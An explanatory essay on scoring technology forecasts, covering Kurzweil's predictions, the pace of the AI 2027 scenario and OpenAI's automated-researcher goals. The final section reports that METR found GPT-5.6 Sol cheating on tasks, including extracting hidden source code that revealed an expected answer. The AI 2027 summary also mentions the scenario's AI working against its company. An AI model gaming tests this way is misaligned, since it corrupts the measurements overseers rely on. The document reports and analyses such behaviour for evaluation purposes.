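| False | 32% | 52% |

The 2009 results also appear in a journal article, *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2014). The shares for 2019 come from Slashdot's *How Accurate Were Ray Kurzweil's Predictions for 2019?*. Because of rounding, neither column adds up to exactly 100%.

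Volunteers rated 42% of Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 24% of his predictions for 2019 as "true" or "weakly true". When Kurzweil graded his own 2009 predictions, he reported a hit rate more than twice as high.

A second group graded the 2009 statements on Youtopia, a volunteering site where people could choose which statements to work on. By their grades, Kurzweil's hit rate was 30%, and 57% of their grades were on the false side, compared with 46% of the first group's. The two groups had almost the same instructions, so changing the raters was enough to lower the hit rate by 12 percentage points.

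### Why the grades differ

Some of Kurzweil's predictions use words like "common" without a number. He predicted that three-dimensional computer chips, which stack circuits in layers, would be in common use by 2009. In early 2010 he claimed that "many if not most" new chips were already three-dimensional. Rennie called them a niche product and cited a 2008 market survey projecting that even in 2015 they would make up about 25% of the memory market and 6% of the rest. By October Kurzweil had narrowed his claim to chips for image sensors and tiny mechanical devices. He may have been right if "common" means standard in at least one kind of product, but he was wrong if it means a quarter of all chips.

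Other predictions describe technology that existed in 2009 but that few people used. For example, Kurzweil predicted computer displays that project images directly onto the eye. He defends this by pointing out that some military units had them and that he never said they would be common. Armstrong set a harder test by instructing raters to ask what a reader in 1999 would have understood, and whether believing the prediction would have helped that reader. A reader who expected such displays in everyday use would have been disappointed.

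A third kind of prediction came true late. Kurzweil expected a top supercomputer to reach 20 petaflops (20 quadrillion operations per second) by 2009, and IBM planned to start running one in 2012. In a reply to Newsweek quoted by the Foresight Institute, he called the prediction "off by a few years", while the magazine's writer called it "wildly, laughably wrong". They agreed on what the prediction meant and when the machine was due, and differed only on how much delay to forgive. A 2012 start is too late for Armstrong's 2011 cut-off and for Kurzweil's own limit for "essentially correct". It would just meet the rule in Fye and colleagues' study, which allows a ten-year forecast to be three years late.

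How a grader splits the text also changes the score. Kurzweil wrote that intelligent roads would be in use for long-distance travel, though local roads would still be mostly conventional. One volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which is one hit out of two if the halves count as separate statements and a miss if they count as a single prediction.

Predictions can also become easier to meet as people retell them. Kurzweil wrote that drones would dominate warfare by 2009, and defended this by citing the wars in Afghanistan and Pakistan. The essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) credits him with predicting that drones would be "commonplace" in military conflicts, which is much harder to dispute. The press made Amodei's prediction about code harder to meet by changing "may" to "will".

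### Telling disagreement about words from disagreement about facts

For the 2019 statements, Armstrong measured agreement among raters using the standard deviation of the grades on each statement. The standard deviation is 0 if everyone gives the same grade and 2 if half say "true" and half say "false". The average was 0.97. It would have been about 1.5 if the raters had assigned the same overall mix of grades at random, so they agreed much more than chance would explain but still differed a lot.

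All the raters agreed that five statements about virtual reality and simulated touch were false, including one that phone calls routinely include three-dimensional images. Raters disagreed most, with a standard deviation of 1.7, about a statement that computing would be "everywhere" and that a student without a computer would "rarely" be a problem. Armstrong suggests that raters may have understood those two words differently.

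Cohen's kappa is a common measure of agreement between two raters that corrects for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 if the raters always agree and 0 if they agree only as often as they would by chance. Correcting for chance matters most when nearly all the predictions on a list failed. Two raters who each mark 90% of the predictions false at random will agree on 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of them, but their kappa will be 0.

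A single kappa doesn't show why people disagree, but comparing kappas from several rounds of grading can. Suppose Nora and Joel grade 100 predictions as true or false. Nora marks 60 true, Joel marks 40 true, and they agree on 60. Chance agreement is 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.48, so

kappa = (0.60 − 0.48) / (1 − 0.48) = 0.23

The graders then score the predictions again after reading the same sales figures and test results. In a third round, they also agree on definitions, for example that "common" means in at least one home in five.

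| What Nora and Joel share | Nora marks true | Joel marks true | They agree on | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original wording | 60 | 40 | 60 | 0.23 |
| The wording and the facts | 60 | 40 | 66 | 0.35 |
| The wording, the facts and the definitions | 50 | 50 | 90 | 0.80 |

Sharing the facts removes 6 of their 40 disagreements, and sharing definitions removes another 24, so most of their dispute was about what words meant. The last ten disagreements could be mistakes or close calls. With a five-point scale like Armstrong's, weighted kappa can treat "true" against "weakly true" as a smaller disagreement than "true" against "false".

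A reader of *Assessing Kurzweil* proposed showing the raters Kurzweil's own arguments to see how far their grades changed. This would test whether he lost points because the raters hadn't heard of the newest products. The same reader thought Kurzweil might be making the opposite mistake and overestimating how widespread new technology was.

### Kurzweil's reply to his critics

Kurzweil replied to his critics in 2010 and 2012, before Armstrong's first panel published its results. His main complaint was that they had picked out his failures. One blogger had questioned seven predictions, and Alex Knapp of Forbes had reported on 12. This is a fair objection to their articles, but not to Armstrong's panels, which covered the whole list.

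Kurzweil also objected to critics who gave his words a narrow modern meaning. He argued that "personal computers" should include phones and music players, since these are computers that serve one person. That seems reasonable, but he stretched other words further. He had predicted that people would typically have at least a dozen computers "on and around their bodies", and he graded this prediction "essentially correct". To get close to a dozen, he included the printer on a person's desk. He expected the total to pass 12 soon because new chips had several processor cores, and he counted each core as a computer.

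Kurzweil sometimes graded himself strictly. He marked his prediction of self-driving cars wrong because the technology was still experimental, although Google's cars had driven more than 200,000 miles by 2012.

Kurzweil defends predictions that come true a few years late by saying that his critics expect them to take decades or centuries longer, or never to come true, rather than just a few more years. He has bet the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor $20,000 that a computer will pass the Turing test by 2029. If one passes in 2033, Kurzweil accepts that Kapor will win the bet, but says that his own vision of the future will have been "essentially correct".

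This works as a comparison between the two men, since a prediction that comes true four years late is closer than one that never comes true. But it is a poor reason to count a late prediction as a hit, particularly for Kurzweil, who says he began making forecasts because most inventions fail through bad timing. Rennie points out that a company that had planned its products around Kurzweil's dates for speech translation or self-driving cars could have been in trouble.

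### What the hit rates can support

Kurzweil described 2009 in the present tense and gave no probabilities, so the volunteers' grades measure his hit rate but not his calibration. Of the 2009 grades other than "cannot decide", 48% were on the true side. If we treat each of these grades as an outcome, his Brier score would be 0.25 if he had been 50% sure of each statement and 0.42 if he had been 90% sure.

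A hit rate also counts bold and safe predictions equally. The prediction for 2019 that raters found most accurate was that the human underclass would still be an issue. Luu's *Futurist predictions* reviews the records of several futurists, one of whom scored 100% by making very conservative predictions. If Kurzweil had added 100 predictions that were certain to come true to his 172 for 2009, his hit rate would have risen from 42% to 63% without any better foresight.

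Graders can't easily correct for this afterwards, because hindsight makes predictions look safer than they were. Commenters on *Assessing Kurzweil* argued at length over his prediction of China's economic rise. One called it obvious, since China already had the world's seventh-largest economy in 1999. Another replied that Japan's boom had looked just as secure before it ended. A third remembered noting in the book's margins, when it came out, which predictions seemed right. Notes like these from many readers would provide a baseline for how likely the predictions seemed at the time.

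Without a baseline, it is hard to say whether 42% is good. Armstrong thinks it is far better than chance, because many of the statements were quite specific, but he admits there is no decent way to work out how many would come true by chance. The blog Cold Takes reports that the science fiction writers Isaac Asimov and Arthur C. Clarke got about half of their long-range predictions right, and Robert Heinlein about 35%. Most of those predictions were for at least 30 years ahead, and different people graded them, so we can't rank Kurzweil against these writers.

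The fall from 42% to 24% fits the idea that predictions get worse at longer range, but several other things changed between the two lists. The 2019 list contains different claims, including the group about virtual reality, which failed together. The five unanimous failures explain little of the fall, though, since removing them would raise the 2019 hit rate only to about 25%.

The deadline was also stricter for the 2019 predictions. Raters had given the 2009 predictions until 2011 to come true, but *Assessing Kurzweil's 1999 predictions for 2019*, the instructions for the second panel, required a statement to be true in 2019 to count. This mattered for his predictions about remote learning, which looked much better in 2020, when the pandemic closed schools. One commenter argued that they still shouldn't count, because Kurzweil had described normal conditions, not an emergency.

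The raters were also different people, and the two panels for 2009 show how much that can affect the score. The fall to 24% is only six percentage points if it is measured from the Youtopia group's 30%.

Some readers suspect that Kurzweil is right about what will happen but too early. He might be about ten years early on everything, or things might take twice as long as he expects. Both theories imply that the 2009 list should have been mostly true by 2019, so telling them apart requires the 2019 list, which should be mostly true by 2029 under the first theory and by 2039 under the second. One reader gave the first theory a 15% chance and the second 25%, while Armstrong expects no such regular pattern. Many of the predictions would stay true once they came true, so the hit rate will probably rise by 2029 under either theory. It would have to rise from 24% to well over half to support the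 first.

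## Grading a scenario by its pace: AI 2027

Kurzweil's readers could only guess how early he was, but the AI Futures Project, an AI forecasting nonprofit, has tried to measure how early its own forecast was. It published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) in April 2025. The scenario follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses AI to speed up its own AI research. In March 2027 OpenBrain has a superhuman coder, a system that does the job of the best human coder faster and cheaply enough to run in many copies. The story then has two endings, "race" and "slowdown". In the race ending, OpenBrain's AI outdoes people at all AI research by August and at every mental task by December. The scenario also includes many figures that readers can check, covering revenue, computing power and test scores.

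### The most likely year is not the median

*AI 2027* is set in 2027 because its authors considered that the most likely year for AGI (the mode), though their medians were somewhat later. Lifland said in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that the timeline was close to lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median when they started writing. That median had moved to 2028 by publication, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*. In that post, co-author Scott Alexander suggests reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

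The mode and the median of a forecast can be years apart. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 25% chance of happening in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 40% later or never. The mode, or most likely year, is 2027, but the median falls in 2029, and the forecast still gives a 75% chance that the event doesn't happen in 2027.

### Why true-or-false marking fits badly

A story with many details is almost sure to be wrong somewhere. If it has 30 independent details and each has a 90% chance of coming true, the chance that they all do is

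0.9³⁰ = 4%

The details of a story are usually linked, which makes the whole story more likely than if they were independent. If a story has 30 details and each has a 97% chance given that all the earlier ones came true, the whole story has about a 40% chance. But links can also spread errors, since a delay in one key development will delay whatever depends on it.

Lifland says that vague claims are more likely to be true, but a detailed story gives people specific hypotheses to examine, even if the whole story is unlikely. Grading scenarios only as true or false would therefore reward vague ones.

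It is better to mark each detail separately, as Armstrong's volunteers did with Kurzweil's predictions, but this still treats a one-month delay the same as an event that never happens. If events happened exactly as the scenario describes but at two-thirds of the speed, a strict grader would mark nearly every dated detail false.

### Measuring the pace

The AI Futures Project compares times instead:

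pace = time the scenario allowed / time reality took

If a level due after 12 months arrives after 18, the pace is 12/18 = 67%. A pace of 100% means reality is on schedule, and a higher pace means it is ahead.

SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix real software problems, is an example of grading a capability by its pace. AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) reports that the best score started at 72% and that AI 2027 predicted 85% by mid-2025. The actual best was 74.5%, a gain of 2.5 points instead of 13. Assuming steady progress in the scenario, a 2.5-point gain would take 19% of the time allowed, so actual progress was 19% of the pace AI 2027 predicted. Respondents to a separate survey also overestimated scores on this test, predicting 88% by the end of 2025, when the actual score was 81%.

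Revenue, by contrast, was ahead of the scenario. According to Todd, the scenario has the leading company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. Reuters had reported in August, citing a source, that Anthropic passed $65 billion by the end of July. Anthropic's figure is 1.7 times the scenario's, but measuring pace requires comparing how long each took to reach the same revenue, so we need the date when the scenario reaches $65 billion.

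The scenario's leading company has $55 billion by the end of 2026. FutureSearch's *AI 2027*, a page by a forecasting company that contributed to the project, gives $100 billion by mid-2027. If revenue grows at a steady percentage rate between those dates, it reaches $65 billion after

6 × ln(65/55) / ln(100/55) = 1.7 months

That is 22.7 months after April 2025. Anthropic took 16 months, so the pace is 22.7/16 = 142%. If the $65 billion figure dates from September, as Todd says, the pace is about 130%.

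Some readers of the August 2026 update objected to using revenue as a stand-in for capability. One noted in a comment on the AI Futures Project post that a company can sell more of its AI's output without getting much closer to AI that works without human coders. The 142% pace for revenue is therefore much weaker evidence about the date of a superhuman coder than about revenue itself.

### The authors' own gradings

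| Date of grading | Result | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | about 65% | predictions for 2025 |
| July 2026 | "more like 75%" | a note added to the February post |
| August 2026 | 70–90% | a revised list of predictions |
| November 2026 | five months ahead | only how much AI speeds up AI progress |

The February grading covered 15 numerical predictions, grouped into categories such as compute (computing power). Averaging the categories gave 58–66%, depending on the choice of means or medians. Averaging the 15 predictions individually gave a mean of 75% and a median of 84%.

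The difference comes mostly from compute, which accounted for seven of the 15 predictions and was mostly on pace. If those seven averaged 95%, for example, the other eight would have averaged about 58%. The authors sensibly preferred the category figure, the less flattering of the two, because they are less uncertain about how much compute companies will have than about how capable it will make AI.

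Averaging paces can also mislead. Suppose two events are due after 12 months, and one happens after 6 months and the other after 24. Their paces are 200% and 50%, which average 125%, so events appear to be ahead of schedule. But they took 15 months on average, three months longer than planned. The geometric mean (the square root of 200% × 50%) is 100%, because twice as fast and twice as slow count as equal and opposite errors.

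The authors' medians were later than the story's dates, so a pace below 100% doesn't mean that AI moved more slowly than they expected. AI 2027 has the superhuman coder arriving after 23 months. Someone whose median was one year later would expect an average pace of 23/35 = 66% until the coder arrives. Lifland's median was 2030, which implies about 37%. The February result was therefore roughly in line with a median one year later than the story, and well ahead of Lifland's forecast.

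### Judging the parts without numbers

The authors assessed the predictions without numbers by commenting on each passage, and concluded that most were on pace. AI 2027 predicted that advertisements in mid-2025 would present AI agents as personal assistants but that the agents wouldn't be widely used. The authors judged this correct, citing a ChatGPT agent that OpenAI promoted by showing it booking a trip. They had put rival companies three to nine months behind the leader, but now think the gap is at most two months.

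They acknowledged that some predictions were easy to get right. For example, the story describes how companies train AI to follow a written list of rules, and they noted that this was already true when they published it. They were less sure about a prediction that AI would no longer say anything as extreme as in 2023–24 without a user prompting it. They left open whether a 2025 case counts, in which a chatbot called itself "MechaHitler" partly because of users' prompts.

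Such verdicts leave a lot of room for judgment. In the story, China's best company is about six months behind OpenBrain in mid-2026. One copy of the August update, on the AI Futures Project site, cites an analysis that puts the gap at about seven months, while another copy gives the gap as four. Both call the prediction "basically right". That verdict would be easier to check if the grader had set an acceptable range beforehand, such as four to eight months. The same update also records a clear miss. In the story, China's government starts merging the country's AI research into one national effort in mid-2026, but the authors saw no sign of this.

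One reader of *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* also pointed out that the story describes companies updating their models "frequently" without giving a number. Another argued that until something goes badly wrong, nobody can grade the claims about whether AI has the goals its developers intended. Grading by pace therefore leaves out much of what the story is about, since OpenBrain's AI ends up working against the company.

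### When the measuring stick changes

The lowest score in February was 17%, for uplift, which is how much AI speeds up AI research. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts considered uplift the most important measure because the scenario depends on AI accelerating its own development. One of the graders replied that the score was so low mainly because they had changed their minds about the starting point. After they published the scenario, a trial by METR found that AI tools had slowed programmers down in early 2025.

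As an invented example, suppose the scenario has AI speeding up research by 10% at the start, rising steadily to 30% after a year. Later evidence shows that the true figures were 0% at the start and 13% after a year.

| Method | Calculation | Pace |
|---|---|---|
| When was this level due? | 13% was due after 1.8 months, and took 12 | 15% |
| How fast did it grow? | 13 points, against 20 expected | 65% |

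The first method shows how far reality is behind the scenario, and the second is a better guide to how fast reality is moving. A grader should report both when the scenario's starting point was wrong.

The grade also depends on the choice of curve. In February, METR's 80% time horizon was moving at 104% of the pace of a central curve from the April 2025 model, but at only 66% of the pace of the published curve, which contained an error. A strict grader would use 66%, because it measures progress against the forecast as published.

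The August list of predictions also differed from February's. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, removed the mid-2025 test scores, where progress had been slow, and the compute predictions for late 2025. Focusing on newer items is reasonable, but we can't tell how much of the rise from 65% to 70–90% came from faster progress and how much from the new list. Grading both lists in August would have shown this.

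The biggest miss in August was public interest in AI, which the authors had measured with one survey. The survey showed no progress, but they felt that AI had become much more prominent and wondered whether they had chosen the wrong measure. A reader of the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* replied that he trusted the survey more than their impressions, because they mostly hear from people who already care about AI. The authors agreed that people should trust the survey if they know nothing else. They added that perhaps they should have excluded public interest, since it doesn't affect the pace of AI progress.

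That last argument is right if the pace is meant to predict when AI will reach the next milestone. But if the aim is to grade the whole scenario, the score should include public interest. The two uses need separate lists of items, and the graders should choose both lists before they see the results, especially since removing public interest would have raised the pace.

### Projecting the pace forward

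In August the authors used the pace to estimate when an "automated coder" would arrive. This is an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It is a slightly easier target than the superhuman coder, and they put its date in the scenario at the start of 2027, 21 months after publication. At 75% of the pace,

21 / 0.75 = 28 months

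which gives August 2027, or "mid-2027" in their words.

| Pace | If due at the start of 2027 | If due in March 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | March 2027 | May 2027 |
| 75% | August 2027 | October 2027 |
| 65% | December 2027 | March 2028 |
| 60% | March 2028 | June 2028 |

The calculation assumes that the average pace so far will continue, but the pace seems to have been rising. At a pace of 65%, events had covered 5.9 months of the story in the nine months to the end of 2025. At 75%, they had covered 12 months by the end of July 2026. In the seven months between, they therefore covered 6.1 months of the story, a pace of about 88%. If that pace continued, the automated coder would arrive earlier, in June 2027. This estimate is rough because the list of predictions changed between the two gradings.

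A more serious problem is that progress speeds up during the scenario. AI 2027 bases its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 largely on extending existing trends. In the scenario's 2027, AI begins to accelerate its own development, and AI 2027 warns that this stage could go up to about five times faster or slower than described. Eighteen months of data on the first stage can show whether the trends held, but not how strong the later acceleration will be.

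The time horizon shows how steep the scenario's predicted growth becomes. A central curve from AI 2027's original model reaches about three work weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR's figure in May 2026 was just over three hours, so reaching 120 hours would take more than five doublings in under eight months. A measure can therefore be on pace in February and far behind by December even if its growth doesn't slow.

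In February the authors adjusted for one effect of this kind, slower growth in compute and staff. Assuming a constant pace of 65%, the period from full coding automation to superintelligence fell between late 2027 and mid-2029. With the adjustment, it fell between mid-2028 and mid-2030. The August calculation included no such adjustment, but Kokotajlo gave that calculation little weight and moved his forecast only one month earlier because of it.

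He was also struck that three other methods, which used different data, gave similar dates. But he chose the inputs for all three. The update admits that the authors may have been unconsciously biased toward their existing views, though they tried not to look at the results first. This makes the agreement less reassuring than agreement among three separate teams would be.

### Five months ahead

The forecasts behind AI 2027 for when AI will be able to code on its own have moved a lot in both directions. In early 2026 they were later than when the story was published. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. By August his median was November 2027, while Halstead's was January 2029 and Lifland's was January 2030.

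Then, in November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, and guessed that AI had caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. The scenario reaches that level five months later, which implies a pace of about 126% (24/19), although a related measure had scored 17% in February.

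In August, even the authors' most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November, which is a logarithmic score of at least 3.2 if the estimate is right. The authors now all expect an AI that is better at AI research than the best human researchers to arrive in 2027.

But METR's estimate is uncertain. METR said it wouldn't be surprised by any overall rate from 1.3 to 3 times the historical one, and the share due to AI is a guess. The authors published their update quickly and warned that it might contain errors. A new estimate of one quantity has changed their forecasts more than all the earlier gradings did, which is a good reason not to rely on any single pace to predict when later events will happen.

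Their new forecasts also assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development by much. If AI companies do slow down and the milestone doesn't arrive in 2027, someone will have to decide whether the slowdown was large enough to cancel the forecast. The forecasters could prevent an argument by saying now how large a slowdown would count.

### Verdicts from outside

Todd calls *AI 2027* one of the most accurate forecasts of the period. He compared revenue himself but took the overall pace of 70–90% from the scenario's authors, so his verdict is only partly independent. Sarma and colleagues recommend that outsiders test influential AI forecasting models by checking their main assumptions and comparing their predictions with what happens. The scenario's authors have published their estimates in a spreadsheet, so others could regrade the predictions with different weights.

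Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* reports that Marcus called the scenario a work of fiction. That fairly describes its form but doesn't help anyone grade its numbers. More usefully, another critic published rival predictions. *My AI Predictions for 2027* (2025) says that by the end of 2027 nothing "particularly scary" will have happened and AI will still not be "meaningfully self-improving". These predictions have a deadline, but the critic would need to say how large a speedup counts as meaningful. If 1.7 times is enough and METR's estimate is right, the second prediction already looks likely to fail.

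Kokotajlo's earlier record is part of the reason people took the scenario seriously. In August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he published "What 2026 Looks Like", a similar story covering the next five years. *AI 2027* credits it with predicting that AI would reason in written steps, that companies would spend $100 million on training a model, and that the US would restrict exports of AI chips. Astral Codex Ten also lists some misses:

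- He expected US limits on selling chips to China in mid-2024, but they came in late 2022.
- He expected AI to win against people at Diplomacy, a board game about negotiation, in 2025, and this also happened in late 2022.
- He expected AI propaganda to increase, and it didn't.

The first two events had paces of roughly 230% and 310%, while the pace for propaganda was close to zero. Their average is 180%, which isn't close to any of the three. A single pace is useful only when most of a scenario's events are early or late by a similar factor.

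Both favorable accounts come from Kokotajlo and his co-authors, who chose which predictions to mention. The hits are still impressive for 2021, but to judge how much better he did than other well-informed people, we would need to know what they expected at the time.

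## From a vague goal to a scorable question: OpenAI's automated researcher

AI 2027 depends on AI taking over AI research, and OpenAI has set deadlines for that. In October 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's CEO, wrote that the company had internal goals of "an automated AI research intern by September of 2026" and "a true automated AI researcher by March of 2028". On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had reached the intern goal "according to our measurements".

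### What counted as an intern

OpenAI's descriptions of both systems changed during the year. The next table draws on Altman's post and The Decoder's *OpenAI targets full-scale autonomous AI researcher by early 2028*, which covers a presentation by Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. The March 2026 descriptions come from a later Decoder article.

| Date | Research intern, due September 2026 | AI researcher, due March 2028 |
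|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Significantly accelerates human research, running on hundreds of thousands of AI chips | Fully autonomous, runs independent research projects |
| March 2026 | Takes on tasks that would take a person a few days | Many agents that together solve complex problems independently, in fields such as math and biology |
| September 2026 | Carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days | Works under human supervision to advance deep learning and alignment (making AI do what people intend) |

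The September definition of the intern leaves out the significant acceleration and the number of chips, and adds that the tasks are well-defined and that people direct the work. The part about a few days' work was public six months before the deadline, so OpenAI didn't invent the whole test at the end. The description of the AI researcher changed from "fully autonomous" to working under supervision, although supervision could just mean that people watch for safety problems.

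Most of the evidence OpenAI gave in September is about how much its researchers use AI. By mid-August the median researcher used more than $600 of AI a day at customer prices. The research staff as a whole ran 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* (2026) points out that this figure measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace. Researchers also ran more experiments each than at any time since January 2025, but they had more computing power too.

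Success rates are closer to the definition. OpenAI used an AI classifier to judge whether agents had completed the tasks researchers gave them, and found that success rates generally rose between January and July. But over half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range needed at least one human intervention. Those tasks are also shorter than the few days of work in the definition, so even these results don't directly test it.

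OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* report (November 2026) estimated how often agents succeeded without human help. Between March and October, the rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

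According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), OpenAI acknowledged that some of the increase may come from researchers delegating different tasks. Suppose agents' success rates stay at 79% for monitoring tasks and 25% for coding tasks. If monitoring grows from 20% to 60% of delegated tasks and coding makes up the rest, the overall success rate rises from 36% to 57% without any improvement in the agents.

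People also still supply most of the ideas. Infobae reports that the researchers who did the initial training of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's main model in September, credited every core idea to a person. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that agents still struggle to plan experiments and that their work can look finished but need substantial correction.

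Whether OpenAI met its intern goal therefore depends on the reading.

| Reading of the intern goal | Verdict for September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Completes some well-defined tasks of a few days, with human help | Met, by OpenAI's own account |
| Completes most such tasks without help | Almost certainly missed, since agents completed only 35% of much shorter tasks in October |
| Significantly accelerates research | Open, because use of AI and numbers of experiments don't show how fast research advances |

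OpenAI says its findings match many of its staff's impression that agents are meaningfully speeding up research. It also warns that overall progress probably won't increase as fast as the usage figures, because people and computing power can still limit it.

### A goal is not a forecast

Altman gave an event and a deadline for each goal but no probability. He wrote that "We may totally fail at this goal", which is consistent with a 20% or an 80% chance of success. A company can sensibly aim for something it expects to miss, because success would be very valuable or because an early deadline makes people work faster. Suppose Altman privately gave the 2028 goal a 30% chance. If OpenAI misses it, his Brier score is 0.09, but a scorer who treated the goal as an 80% forecast would give him 0.64.

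OpenAI can also influence the result by moving staff and computing power to the project or by deciding to stop. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, reports that around the time of the September announcement, Pachocki published his own post calling on AI companies to slow down voluntarily. If OpenAI misses March 2028 because it paused for safety reasons, that would be only weak evidence that its leaders misjudged the technology. A scorer should ask them for two probabilities, one for the event and one that assumes no long pause.

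OpenAI shouldn't be the only resolver either. Gear Live's *OpenAI Says It Built an ‘Automated Research Intern’* (2026) points out that OpenAI set the goal, wrote the definition, took the measurements and published the grade. Kurzweil also graded his own predictions, and he gave himself about twice the hit rate that volunteers did. But OpenAI has records of its agents' work that outsiders can't see, so a resolver who ignored its evidence would know less. It makes more sense for OpenAI to supply the evidence and for other people to decide whether it met the goal.

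Even outside evaluators depend on the company's permission. In June, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol with access to the model's written reasoning. The agreement required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve METR's post before publication. METR says their review did not change its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on private information. A resolver for the 2028 goal should have a contract that lets OpenAI remove trade secrets but not block the verdict.

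### Writing questions for March 2028

The first step is to copy the exact words, with the speaker and the date. A scorer grading the October 2025 goal should use its original wording and treat the September 2026 version as a new statement. The scorer also has to choose an exact deadline, because "by March" could mean the first or the last day of the month. The later date, 31 March 2028, is more generous to OpenAI.

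Asked when AGI would arrive, Altman said OpenAI's goal was to have a true automated AI researcher by March 2028 and "define what that means" (TechRadar, *OpenAI roadmap revealed*, 2025). He left the definition open, but Harvey, in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI’s Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028* (2025), took him to mean AI that can handle entire research projects autonomously.

The next step is to write two to four readings that a reasonable listener could have had in mind. With more than four, forecasters would spend their time on small differences in wording. Each reading needs an indicator (a published number) and a question for a panel of judges. The three below cover the main disagreements about the 2028 goal, though the numbers in them are only suggestions.

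| Reading | What the system does by 31 March 2028 | Indicator | Question for the panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | Completes month-long projects on questions that people set | OpenAI's success rate on its longest tasks | Did it complete at least 10 of 20 test projects? |
| Independent | Chooses its own questions and gets no help before it reports | Share of core ideas that OpenAI's researchers credit to AI | Did it produce three results worth publishing, with no human help in the logs? |
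| Speed-up | Makes OpenAI's research advance at least twice as fast as it would without AI | An outside estimate of how much AI speeds up progress | Does the evidence support a factor of two or more? |

Indicators are easy to check, but they can fail to capture what people care about. In one forecasting tournament, a question meant to track Chinese aggression at sea resolved yes because a Chinese fisherman had stabbed a South Korean coast guard officer. A panel can judge what people care about directly, though its members may disagree. Using both indicators and a panel makes it easier to notice when one of them gives the wrong answer.

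A full question for the supervised reading might be: "Between 1 January 2027 and 31 March 2028, will an OpenAI system complete at least 10 of 20 AI research projects chosen by a five-person panel? Two outside researchers must each estimate that a project would take a skilled researcher about four weeks. People may set the research question and approve spending, but they may not suggest ideas or correct the system's work. A project counts as complete if at least three panelists judge that the final report answers the question correctly. The aim is to test whether the system can do a researcher's job under supervision."

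To make the judging fairer, the panel could mix the system's reports with reports by people and grade them all without knowing which is which.

The scorer should also decide in advance how much weight each reading gets, because by 2028 people will already know which reading suits OpenAI. One way is to show Altman's October 2025 words to 20 people who know the field and ask which reading is closest to how they would have understood them. If ten choose the independent reading, it gets half the weight.

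### Choosing the resolver and settling ambiguity

On a panel of five, OpenAI could nominate one person, a critic of the goal could nominate another, and the two could agree on the remaining three. The question should also name someone to appoint replacements. This matters little for a 2028 deadline, but the same question will also have a 2051 deadline, and few of the original panelists may be available by then.

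No set of criteria will cover every case. *Systematizing Epistemics*, an essay on resolving forecasts, compares trying to list a rule for every case in advance with stating some principles and trusting a resolver to apply them. The essay recommends naming the final decision-maker beforehand and stating the question's purpose, so that the purpose can guide the decision if the wording proves ambiguous.

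In the comments, the essay's author adds that the purpose should decide between meanings when the wording is ambiguous, but shouldn't change the result when the wording is clear. A reader objected that wording that seems clear to one person can be ambiguous to another.

The author's rule is still a good one, though it sometimes gives unsatisfying results. A Metaculus question about a Democratic majority in the US Senate required at least 51 seats. The Democrats ended up with 50 and controlled the Senate through the vice president's casting vote. Many people would call that a majority, but Metaculus applied the 51-seat rule and resolved the question as no. Forecasters could at least have predicted from the text that 50 seats would not count.

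### When an indicator stops working

METR's time horizon looks like a natural indicator for an automated researcher. But when METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. METR calculated the model's 50% time horizon (the length of task it completes half the time) in three ways.

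| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval | "At least 24 hours?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | No |
| Leave out those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | Yes |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | not given | Yes |

A question that asked only whether the model's time horizon was at least 24 hours would have had no agreed answer. METR doesn't consider any of the three estimates robust. The standard method gives a rule for scoring the question as "no", but that answer is far from certain because the interval runs from 5 to 40 hours.

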